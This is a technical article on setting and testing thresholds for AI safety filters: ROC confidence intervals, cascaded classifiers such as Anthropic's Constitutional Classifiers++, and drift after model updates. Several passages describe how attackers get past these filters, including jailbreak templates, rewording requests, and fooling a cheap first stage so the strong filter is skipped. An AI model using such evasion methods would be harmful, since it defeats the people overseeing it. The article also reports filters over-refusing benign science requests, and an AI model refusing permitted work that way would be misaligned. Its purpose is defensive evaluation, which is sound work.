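Dowd, Blette and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis*, simulated the effect of ignoring uncertainty in the threshold, using datasets with 60 items in each group. At a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, a Wilson interval that treated the threshold as known contained the true detection rate only 72% of the time, while a bootstrap interval contained it 96% of the time. The bootstrap resamples the original dataset with replacement and repeats the whole calculation on each resample, including the choice of threshold. Anything else estimated from the data also needs to be re-estimated on each resample. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) reports that holding one fitted parameter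 fixed across the resamples can produce intervals that miss the true value far too often.

The bootstrap can't supply information that the sample lacks. In simulations by Dowd and colleagues, the true detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 0.27% was 10%, but the average estimate was 22%, and the bootstrap interval contained the true rate only 40% of the time. The most extreme of 60 harmless scores corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1.6% on average, so the sample rarely contains a score extreme enough to set a threshold at 0.27%. A test with 1,000 harmless requests has a similar problem at 0.1%, where a single request sets the threshold.

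### Zero observed false alarms

If a filter flags none of the 10,000 harmless requests, the textbook interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) has zero width. The bootstrap has the same flaw, because resampling a set with no false alarms never produces one. An exact calculation puts the upper 95% limit on the false-alarm rate at about three divided by the number of requests, or 0.03%. On the service with A and B, that rate would mean 300 false alarms a day. The same arithmetic gives the minimum sample for certifying a threshold.

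Zero false alarms in a test is also weak evidence that one filter is better than another. Suppose one filter flags none of 1,000 harmless requests and another flags three. If both were equally prone to false alarms, all three would still come from the same filter one time in four.

### Requests that come in groups

The intervals so far assume the requests are independent. Suppose the 10,000 harmless requests came from 500 conversations of 20 requests each, and that false alarms within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2. The test would then give only as much information as about 2,080 independent requests, and the interval around 0.1% would widen to roughly 0.03% to 0.36%.

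Fogliato and colleagues studied this problem in face recognition, where one photograph appears in many comparisons. Fifty people with five photographs each give 30,625 comparisons between different people, but these comparisons are far from independent. In one simulation, two algorithms had the same true error rate, but confidence intervals that ignored the overlap could have led a reader to conclude that one was worse. The Wilson interval was reliable once the team replaced $n$ with an effective sample size that accounted for the overlap.

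For safety filters, the simplest fix is to resample whole conversations, or whole sources, instead of rows. This matters for the harmful examples too. Two hundred attacks made from ten jailbreak templates may provide little more information than ten attacks if a filter tends to catch all or none of the attacks from a template.

### Comparing two filters on the same items

Two separate intervals that overlap don't show that two filters are equally good. Both filters usually find the same requests hard, so much of the sampling error is shared, and it cancels in the difference. A paired bootstrap takes advantage of this:

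1. Score every item with both filters.
2. Draw harmless conversations with replacement until there are as many as in the original test, and do the same for harmful ones. Keep every request in each conversation, with both filters' scores.
3. On this new dataset, set each filter's threshold at the chosen false-alarm rate and find its detection rate, or calculate its partial area.
4. Record A's result minus B's.
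5. Repeat at least 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

The software by Robin and colleagues uses 2,000 repetitions by default, which they consider enough for one significant digit. They used 10,000 to get a second digit. In their data on brain bleeding, the best predictor had a partial area of 0.031, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.050, so even the first digit was uncertain.

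How much does pairing help? Suppose A flags 132 of the 200 harmful requests at the 1% ceiling and B flags 104, a difference of 14 points. If each filter had been tested on its own 200 requests, the interval for the difference would be about 4 to 24 points. If both were tested on the same 200, and 90 were flagged by both, 42 only by A and 14 only by B, the interval narrows to about 7 to 21. (Both calculations treat the thresholds as fixed.)

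The same reasoning gives a rough sample size. If the filters disagree on a share $q$ of the harmful items and their detection rates differ by $d$, then an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level takes about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,q}{d^2}$$

independent harmful items. With 28% disagreement, as in the example, a 14-point difference takes about 110 items and a 5-point difference about 880. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, likewise list the correlation between two tests and the size of the difference among the things that determine how large a comparison of full areas must be.

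Pairing doesn't help if the filters run at different false-alarm rates. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared monitors that read a model's activations with the model's own refusals. They set each monitor's threshold to flag exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. At that rate, the monitor that read activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, against 32% for refusals. Part of the lead arose because they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which missed replies that hedged or declined in other words.

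### Does a partial area need more data?

A partial area uses fewer of the harmless examples than the full area, which can reduce its statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* argues that analysts may as well compare the full areas, which are less noisy, if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, possibly after rescaling, because two ROC curves then can't cross. In data on 53 ovarian tissue samples, two genes differed significantly by full area (p = 0.027) but not by partial area up to a 20% false-alarm rate (p = 0.141).

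The same article also has an opposite case, in which two blood markers for a lung-lining cancer differed far more clearly by partial area (p < 0.001) than by full area (p = 0.043). One marker's curve plainly didn't fit the bell-curve model. The article recommends first testing whether the curves fit the model, and using the full area if the test finds no departure. That seems risky with 53 samples, because a test that small could easily miss one.

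Ma, Bandos and Gur (2015), in *On the use of partial area under the ROC curve*, found that statistical power depends on the shape of the ROC curves, even when they don't cross. When the curves are nearly straight over much of their length, those stretches carry little information, and leaving them out can raise the power. When the scores follow normal distributions and the curves bend more strongly, widening the range often increases the difference in area faster than the noise, so using the full area gives more power.

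*Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (Wechsung and Konietschke, 2021) reports simulations that favour partial areas more strongly. With 100 cases per group, one comparison of partial areas detected a difference 88% of the time, against 55% for full areas. But the difference had the same absolute size for both measures, which made it relatively much larger for the partial area. That area covered only false-alarm rates up to 80% and detection rates above 60%, so it could be at most 0.32. The false-alarm ceilings in the simulations were also far too high for the results to show what happens at false-alarm rates below 1%.

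For A and B, the full area's statistical power would be a drawback. B has the larger full area but is the wrong filter, so a bigger test would only make an operator more confident in the wrong choice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues point out in *A non-parametric method for the comparison of partial areas under ROC curves* that when curves cross without such a large overall gap, comparing full areas may miss the difference.

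### Fixing the range before the test

In McClish's head-scan example, which Carrington and colleagues describe, one reader's curves with and without clinical history differed significantly at a 10% false-alarm rate but not over the range from zero to 10%. Someone who wanted to show that history helps could have reported only the first result. The curves apparently come from an experiment by McNeil (1983) in which four readers judged 89 scans. Averaged over all four readers, history significantly raised the area under the full curve, from 0.944 to 0.977.

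Wechsung and Konietschke compared three markers for prostate cancer in 146 patients, using the full area and four partial areas.

| False-alarm ceiling | Detection floor | p-value | p-value corrected for five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.382 | 0.518 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.259 | 0.518 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.069 | 0.207 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.051 | 0.204 |

One of the five appears significant before correction, but none is afterward. Wechsung and Konietschke conclude that the results justify a new study with the range defined in advance. A correction works only if the analyst reports every range tried, including those ruled out by looking at a chart.

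A team that doesn't know its usable range can explore on one dataset and test on another. McClish (1990), in *Determining a Range of False-positive Rates for Which ROC Curves Differ*, offers a method for the first step. The team can also split one dataset repeatedly. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that handle images and text, split its groups of related items in half, chose a threshold on one half and scored it on the other, using a new split in every bootstrap repetition.

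For the operator of A and B, the range follows from the 1% ceiling, which was set before anyone drew a curve.

### Harmful items labelled harmless

More data doesn't fix wrong labels. If one in 1,000 items labelled harmless is in fact harmful, and a filter catches 60% of those, then a filter with no true false alarms still measures 0.06%. In general, if $\varepsilon$ is the share of mislabelled items,

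$$\text{measured false-alarm rate}=(1-\varepsilon)F+\varepsilon D$$

The better a filter is at detecting harm, the more this error counts against it. With one label in 1,000 wrong, an operator who sets thresholds at a measured rate of 0.1% would make both filters flag too little. A's true detection rate would fall from 55% to about 35%, and B's from 20% to about 17%. At the 1% ceiling, A would lose only about half a percentage point and B about one.

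A carefully made test can realistically have one item in 1,000 wrongly labeled safe. When five reviewers checked all 1,000 recorded agent tasks in *ATBench* (2026), they changed five verdicts, one of them from safe to unsafe. Wrong labels are much more common among the items a filter flags, because a good filter gives high scores to unsafe items that were mislabeled as safe. *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes a safety filter, reports that a notable portion of the filter's apparent false alarms had debatable labels. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined eight false alarms and found two doubtful labels, including a "benign" label on a request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls.

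Because of this concentration, the operator can fix the problem by rechecking only the items labelled harmless that score above the loosest threshold under consideration. With 10,000 harmless requests and a 1% ceiling on false alarms, that is about 100 items for each filter, and fewer than 200 in total if the two sets overlap. Mislabelled items that score lower don't count as false alarms, so they barely affect the result. After removing the mislabelled items, the operator resets the thresholds and checks anything newly flagged.

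The audit has to cover both filters' top items, or the audited filter gets an unfair advantage. Reviewers also shouldn't know which items a filter flagged. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used blind review to check an automated judge of whether attacks on chatbots had succeeded. Reviewers relabelled all 84 responses on which the judge and the original human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They found that two of the ten apparent false alarms were successful attacks and 16 of the 74 apparent misses were failed attacks.

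Moving the newly found harmful items into the harmful half of the test would inflate the detection rate, because those items were found only when a filter flagged them. Adding six of them to the existing 200 would raise a measured detection rate from 55% to 56% even if the filter had not improved.

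## Chaining a cheap filter with a stronger one

Filter B catches 90% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but the operator can't refuse that many harmless requests. If B's flags only sent requests to a stronger filter, most users with harmless requests would notice at most a short delay. The 1% ceiling would then apply to final refusals rather than to B's flags. In this arrangement, called a cascade, a cheap filter screens all traffic and sends suspicious items to a stronger filter, which decides whether to block them. The cheap filter can flag several percent of traffic, limited mainly by the cost of the second check.

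### The arithmetic of two stages

A cascade blocks only what both filters flag. Let $D_1$ and $F_1$ be the shares of harmful and harmless items that the cheap filter escalates, and let $D_{2|1}$ and $F_{2|1}$ be the shares of those escalated items that the strong filter flags. Then

$$D=D_1\times D_{2|1},\qquad F=F_1\times F_{2|1},\qquad \text{cost}=c_1+e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of one check by each filter and $e$ is the share of traffic escalated. When harm is rare, $e$ is almost the same as $F_1$.

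Suppose the cheap filter escalates 5% of harmless requests and 95% of harmful ones, and the strong filter flags 1% of the harmless requests and 85% of the harmful ones that reach it. Each check by the cheap filter uses 0.1% as much computing as the chatbot, and each check by the strong filter uses 25% as much. The service with a million requests a day would then have the following numbers.

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
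|---|---|---|
| Arriving | 100 | 999,900 |
| Escalated by the cheap filter | 95 | 49,995 |
| Blocked by the strong filter | 81 | 500 |

The whole cascade has a detection rate of about 81% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. It uses 1.35% as much computing as the chatbot (0.1% for the cheap filter plus 5% of the strong filter's 25%), while running the strong filter on everything would use 25%. About 14% of the cascade's blocks are correct, compared with at most 5.2% for filter A alone.

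A team has to measure the strong filter's rates on the requests that the cheap filter escalates. Only the 5% of harmless requests that looked suspicious to the cheap filter reach the strong one, so it will usually make more mistakes on them than on ordinary traffic. Suppose a separate test had shown that the strong filter flags 0.1% of all harmless requests. Multiplying 5% by 0.1% would predict 50 false alarms a day, but there would be 500 if the cheap filter also flagged half of the harmless requests that the strong filter flags. A team can avoid this error by testing the two filters in sequence on the same traffic.

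A cascade can also change which filter is the better choice. The next table compares A and B when each is placed in front of the same strong filter. It assumes that A and B each have an overhead of 0.1%, and that the strong filter flags 1% of the harmless requests and 85% of the harmful ones it receives, whichever filter comes first.

| False-alarm rate of the cheap filter | Detection with A first | Detection with B first | Cascade's false-alarm rate | Computing cost |
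|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **56%** | 44% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 5% | 63% | **68%** | 0.05% | 1.35% |
| 10% | 66% | **77%** | 0.1% | 2.6% |

B is the better first stage if the strong filter can handle more than 3.8% of traffic, where the two curves cross. With B escalating 10% of traffic, the cascade catches about 77 harmful requests a day and wrongly blocks 1,000 harmless ones. A alone at the ceiling catches 66 and wrongly blocks 10,000. The partial area up to 1% was the right measure for choosing a single filter here, but using it to choose the first stage would lead to the wrong choice. A team choosing a first stage should compare filters at the escalation rate the strong filter can handle.

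### Setting the two thresholds together

The strong filter only checks requests that the cheap filter flags, so the cascade can't detect more than the cheap filter does. In the worked case, a perfect strong filter would raise detection from 81% to 95%, the cheap filter's own detection rate. With A in front at a 5% false-alarm rate, the limit would be 74%.

This is a reason to lower the cheap filter's threshold, but doing so has two costs. The strong filter has to check more requests, and it also has to be stricter. To keep the cascade's false-alarm rate at 0.05%, the strong filter could flag 5% of the harmless requests it receives if the cheap filter escalated 1% of them. It could flag only 1% if the cheap filter escalated 5%, and only 0.5% if it escalated 10%. The best pair of thresholds therefore depends on both filters, and a team has to search for it:

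1. Decide how much traffic the strong filter can handle, given the budget for computing and the delay that users will accept.
2. Choose several thresholds for the cheap filter that stay within that share.
3. For each one, run harmless examples through both filters and find the lowest threshold for the strong filter that keeps the whole cascade under the false-alarm ceiling.
4. Compare the detection rates of these pairs on harmful examples and keep the best pair.
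5. Fix the cheap filter's threshold, and certify the strong filter's threshold on new harmless examples.

For the last step, the team can treat the cascade as one filter. They can give each request that the cheap filter lets through the lowest possible score, give each escalated request the strong filter's score, and set the threshold with the usual ranking rule. A 0.05% ceiling requires 5,990 harmless examples. At a 5% escalation rate, about 300 of them would reach the strong filter, which is roughly the minimum needed to certify a 1% rate on escalated requests alone.

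In their 2025 work on cheap filters, Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the cheap filter to rate a harmful prompt as clearly safe bypasses the strong one. A cheap filter that escalates 95% of harmful requests in a fixed test may escalate far fewer once attackers start looking for harmful prompts it misses.

### When the pair beats the stronger filter

Cunningham and colleagues found that putting a cheap filter in front of a stronger one can improve results as well as save money. They used their largest and most expensive classifier as the second stage, tried cheaper filters as the first, and varied the share of prompts that went on to the second stage. For many first stages, the pair scored slightly higher on the log-scaled partial area than the expensive classifier alone across a range of settings. The cheap filter only decided which prompts to escalate, so the gain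 did not come from averaging scores.

They attribute this to the two filters making different mistakes. With a low enough threshold, the weaker filter removes many of the harmless prompts that the stronger filter would have flagged, but few of the harmful ones.

Suppose the strong filter alone catches 82% of harmful requests at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 90% at a rate of 2%. The cheap filter escalates 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the strong filter's. The operator can then use the strong filter's 2% threshold, because the cheap filter escalates only 5% of the harmless requests that the strong filter would flag. The cascade's false-alarm rate is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. Its detection rate is 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, compared with 82% for the strong filter alone at the same false-alarm rate.

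If both filters flagged the same harmless requests, the cheap filter would remove none of the strong filter's false alarms and would still miss some harmful requests. A smaller copy of the strong filter, trained on the same data, may therefore be a worse choice for the cheap filter than one that works differently, even if the copy is more accurate.

The gain was small, and Cunningham and colleagues say it may not carry over to a system under attack. They also found that a cascade can do worse than its cheap filter alone if the cheap filter's threshold is too high, because the cascade treats everything below that threshold as harmless. To improve the cascade, they suggest including the cheap filter's score in the final decision, or using the cheap filter alone to classify clearly harmful cases as well as clearly harmless ones.

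### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a cascade that combines both scores, and it reports results from live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues developed the cascade in stages, starting with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with the prompt that led to it. This classifier was harder to get past than Anthropic's previous system but needed 50% more computing.

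Next they built a cascade from two language models, the cheaper of which cost about a third as much to run as the stronger one. They set the strong model's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. They set the cheap model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests. About 10% of traffic then reached the strong model.

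This design's weakness is that the first-stage model uses most of the compute. If a strong check takes 1 unit, the formula gives 0.33 units per exchange for the first-stage model and only 0.1 for the strong one, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share. Any large saving had to come from the first stage, so they replaced its model with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute.

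In the final system, the second stage is a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. For escalated exchanges, the weighted sum that decides on a refusal is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, an exchange that scores 2 on the probe and −3 on the classifier gets a combined score of −0.25. The probe's score still counts after escalation, but a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh it.

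The team had evidence that the two filters complement each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get around the safeguards, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers. The team chose the best weights for each combination on the test data, which inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did. This would be a serious fault if the probe worked alone, but here the flagged requests only go on to a second check.

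From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring the traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore flagged about 0.9% of what it received, close to the 1% in the worked case above. The paper doesn't explain how the team set the final system's thresholds.

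| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous system | Queries refused on live traffic | Serious attacks found | Queries from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The clearest result is the saving in compute. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and an eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the previous system added 23.7% to compute and that the new one would add roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

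The improvement in refusals depends on which figure is used for the previous system. Anthropic first published a rate of 0.38% in 2025, but the new paper's table gives 0.073% for its own version of that system, with thresholds set on WildChat. The final system refuses 87% less often if the baseline is 0.38%, which is the comparison in Anthropic's summary, and about 32% less often if it is 0.073%. It refuses slightly more often than the cascade without a probe. All four systems in the table refused less than 0.1% of live queries, although most of the thresholds were set on WildChat, so a rate set on public chats doesn't carry over exactly to live traffic.

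Anthropic paid outside testers to attack each system. In the table, a serious attack is one that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious attack, after 30 hours of work. No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail, and neither did any paid tester's attack on the earlier cascade. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find attacks on the earlier cascade that worked across the questions, using substantial effort and automated tools.

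One success in 198,000 queries is the lowest rate in the table, at about 0.005 per thousand, but one success is too few to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier cascade, testers would have found at most one serious attack almost half the time. Even if it were no better than the previous system, a result this favourable compared with that system's 13 attacks would happen about one time in seven. These calculations treat queries as independent, but one skilled tester may send thousands. Anthropic also changed four of the eight questions, the payments and the guarded model between some of the tests. The results are good evidence that the much cheaper system wasn't dramatically weaker, but only weak evidence that it was stronger.

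### What laboratories publish about their operating points

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports the flag rate on live traffic but measures robustness by attacks found rather than by detection rate, so those figures aren't enough to place the final system on a ROC chart.

Anthropic has mostly published comparisons for its Fable models. It says that it can adjust the size of its "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic intentionally blocked almost all biology queries, which put the biology filter close to the top right corner of the ROC chart. The August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, so roughly 15% of biology queries would still have gone to the weaker model if the mix of queries stayed the same. This figure doesn't measure how much harm the new filter misses. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards produce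 fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to fire than Opus 5's.

Outside tests give a rough idea of how broad the launch setting was. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% with the safeguards on. If blocked questions were scored as wrong, the filters blocked about four in ten of these harmless questions.

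OpenAI also uses a cascade, described in the July 2026 system card (safety report) for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that reasons about OpenAI's policy decides whether to block the reply. Because the first stage detects topics rather than harm, it must escalate many harmless conversations. For higher-risk uses of two of the models, another filter reads the model's activations and pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether it is harmful, so a false alarm from that filter only delays the reply.

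OpenAI gives detection rates for the two-stage system as a whole.

| Area | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

These detection rates come from a deliberately hard test that mixes borderline cases from real traffic, cases from OpenAI's own investigations and synthetic examples, so detection of more obvious misuse is probably higher. But the rates are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report a false-alarm rate or the share of traffic escalated alongside them, and a filter that blocked every conversation about cybersecurity would score 100% on this test.

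The table also suggests that the checks on prompts and replies miss many of the same cases. If "overall" means that at least one of the two checks flagged the case, the overall rates would be about 99% for biology and 95% for cybersecurity if the misses were independent. In cybersecurity, checking prompts as well as replies adds less than one percentage point to the overall rate. OpenAI says that it trains the chatbot's own refusals separately from the filters so that the safeguards' errors are less correlated.

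High detection on a fixed test doesn't show that a system can withstand attack. In every round of testing that OpenAI describes, the UK government's AI Security Institute found cybersecurity attacks that worked across many tasks, often within hours. The institute had more access to the safeguards' workings than a real attacker would. OpenAI worked to fix the specific attacks before launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

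OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* covers a public model similar to the reasoning model in the second stage. The larger version has F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3% on two public moderation tests. An F1 score of 82.9% could mean 93% detection with 75% precision or 75% detection with 93% precision, and those two filters would behave very differently in use. OpenAI notes that the model can take a lot of time and compute, which is a good reason to put it behind a first stage that uses less.

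OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is rare in reporting both how often the model with its safeguards refused harmful requests and how often it allowed benign ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the tests.

| Model with safeguards | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.9% | 4.7% |

Astra's safeguards stop more harm than Sol's, but also more legitimate work. If these rates held on the service that A and B guard, switching from Sol to Astra would stop about 2,200 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one. An operator who thinks a miss is 5,000 times as bad as a false alarm would accept that, but one with a 1% ceiling would not. The benign requests in such a test are presumably questions about biology, which are only a small part of ordinary traffic, so far fewer users would be refused in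 practice. The rates also don't describe the filters alone, because they include the chatbot's own refusals and answers so evasive that they counted as refusals.

SecureBio later tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations, which helps to separate the effect of the filters from the chatbot's own behavior. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the biology filters switched off rarely refused the requests in one test of dangerous assistance. All versions with the full production safeguards always refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

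## When a threshold stops behaving as it did in testing

A threshold that gives filter A a 1% false-alarm rate at launch can give 2% a few months later, even if nobody has changed the filter. Low false-alarm rates are especially fragile because the threshold sits far in the tail of the scores for harmless requests, where a small shift in scores puts many more requests over the threshold.

Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). A threshold that flags 0.1% of them lies 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. If every score rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 2.79 above the new mean and flags 0.26%. On the service that A and B guard, that would stop about 1,600 more harmless requests a day. For a threshold $z$ standard deviations above the mean and a small shift of $\delta$, the false-alarm rate grows by a factor of roughly

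$$\frac{F_{\text{new}}}{F_{\text{old}}}\approx e^{z\delta}$$

so the same shift does more damage at stricter thresholds. A wider spread of scores has a similar effect.

| Original false-alarm rate | After a shift of 0.3 standard deviations | After a 10% wider spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 12% |
| 1% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.26% | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 0.031% | 0.036% |

Real scores are rarely normally distributed, and thicker tails would make these factors smaller. If harmful and harmless scores rose by the same amount, the full area under the ROC curve wouldn't change.

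### When harmless traffic differs from the test

*Beyond AUROC* set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate using 200 prompts that people had written to train chatbots, then applied those thresholds to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless user prompts, depending on which model it guarded. Chance variation in a sample of 200 would plausibly explain a rate of up to about 9%. MTK also had fewer false alarms when its threshold was set using an equally small sample of real prompts.

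The unrealistic threshold also made detection look better. On Llama 2, MTK seemed to catch 96.5% of attacks, averaged over twelve types, but it caught 57% with a threshold set on real users' prompts. For one type of attack, detection rose from 11% to 100% as the false-alarm rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a slight drift can make a filter start or stop catching most attacks of a given type.

The threshold in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* held up even less well. It flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two models. After the request templates and source formats changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's. For the first model, it also caught only 1 of the 19 replies it was meant to catch, while a looser threshold had caught 11.

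Certified thresholds can fail in the same way. Gao certified some for at most 10% false alarms on AgentDojo, the test with malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. The final test used different user tasks from the calibration set, and Gao's three main monitors each wrongly flagged 14 or 15 of 75 cases (18.7% to 20%). Without a shift between the two sets, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been only about 0.2%.

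A filter can also refuse a smaller share of live traffic than it did in testing. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and on live traffic these refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Their two cascades refused 0.036% and 0.050%, but this is weaker evidence of a shift because we don't know whether either cascade as a whole was set to refuse 0.1%. The systems also guarded different models.

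A threshold that errs on the strict side catches fewer harmful requests. If the operator aimed for 0.1% with filter A and got 0.038%, A would catch about 21 harmful requests a day instead of 55.

Deliberately borderline test prompts can also make a filter's false-alarm rate look higher than it will be in use, as Cunningham and colleagues warned about their 2025 test of low-compute filters. Testers favor harmless prompts that sound dangerous because ordinary ones rarely set off a filter. Suppose such prompts make up half of a test but only one in 200 live requests, and a filter flags 10% of them and 0.02% of everything else. The false-alarm rate would be 5% on the test and 0.07% in use. An operator can correct for this by measuring the rate for each kind of prompt separately and weighting it by that kind's share of live traffic.

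People disagree about how much false alarms on odd prompts matter. In tests from early 2025, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* found that some specialised filters flagged any question inside a known jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. A commenter objected that harmless users don't use jailbreaks, and asked how many very harmful requests a filter catches at a very low false-alarm rate on real traffic. The reply was that some people send convoluted prompts for harmless reasons, such as writing fiction. A sample of live traffic would show how common these prompts are.

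### When the guarded model changes

Probes are especially vulnerable to updates to the guarded model because they read its activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the guarded model with a related public version. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine tests, most of which replaced a base model with its chat version. In another nine tests, mostly between successive chat models or training stages, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one.

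| Update | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Full area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 1% to about 2.3% | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 1% to about 0.06% | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The full area never moved by more than 0.006 in the eighteen tests, so a team that tracked only that would have noticed nothing. The last row is the most worrying because the filter's detection rate halved, but users would have seen fewer refusals and had no reason to complain.

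Changes in the mean and spread of the scores for harmless inputs explained most of these failures. In the second phase, which also covered other layers of the models, these changes accounted for the new false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests, including 17 of the 22 in which the rate had changed.

Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that updates can also damage the ranking. Across 2,520 tests, further training of the guarded model cut a probe's full area by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save computing, did so in under 4%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, probes that look for harmful requests lost a median of 10 percentage points of detection. Shire and Kim's rankings may have held up better because they averaged over many tokens and chose the best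 layer, while Duan's probes read a single token at six fixed depths.

Duan also tested a repair that maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's and needs no new labels. Judged by the full area under the curve, it worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two versions of this repair. One left the false-alarm rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in every case, and the other did so in a third to two thirds of cases. Recomputing the threshold on stored harmless prompts was simpler and worked better. In the first nine tests, it brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 4% of the target.

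Updates can affect a separate text filter even though it doesn't read the chatbot's activations. A new chatbot writes different replies, and retraining the filter changes all its scores.

### When people adapt

A fixed test set contains only attacks that somebody has already thought of. Real attackers see which requests the service refuses and keep using the ones that get through, so the filter usually catches a smaller share of attacks in use than it did in testing.

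Rewording a request and trying again also helps attackers. If someone words a request three ways, and A catches each version independently 66% of the time, at least one version gets through 71% of the time. But A also catches at least one version 96% of the time, which is a reason to monitor accounts as well as single requests.

Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular attacks by human testers because a team that relies on automated tests can overfit to a limited set of cases. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through no matter how good the classifier was. The operator therefore needs testers to attack the whole service, and to keep doing so as attackers learn.

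### What an average can hide

The 1% ceiling is an average over all harmless requests. Suppose 2% of those requests come from biologists, and the filter flags 20% of the biologists' requests. The filter still meets the ceiling if it flags 0.6% of everyone else's, even though it flags biologists' requests more than 30 times as often. The gap was also wide for Fable 5's launch filters, which fired in under 5% of sessions but apparently blocked about four in ten graduate-level science questions.

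Gao found a hint of the same problem among agent tasks. At the threshold meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor that used only visible information had a rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging app. Both figures are based on only two false alarms, which both occurred in Slack.

The evidence on languages is stronger. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open filters in eleven languages. The harmless test cases closely resembled hate speech, and the harmful ones expressed hate without slurs or insults.

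| Filter and language | Harmless cases flagged | Harmful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier, French | 42% | 54% |
| Toxicity classifier, Portuguese | 58% | 25% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, English | 26% | 9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% |
| PolyGuard, English | 61% | 1% |
| PolyGuard, Arabic | 69% | 16% |

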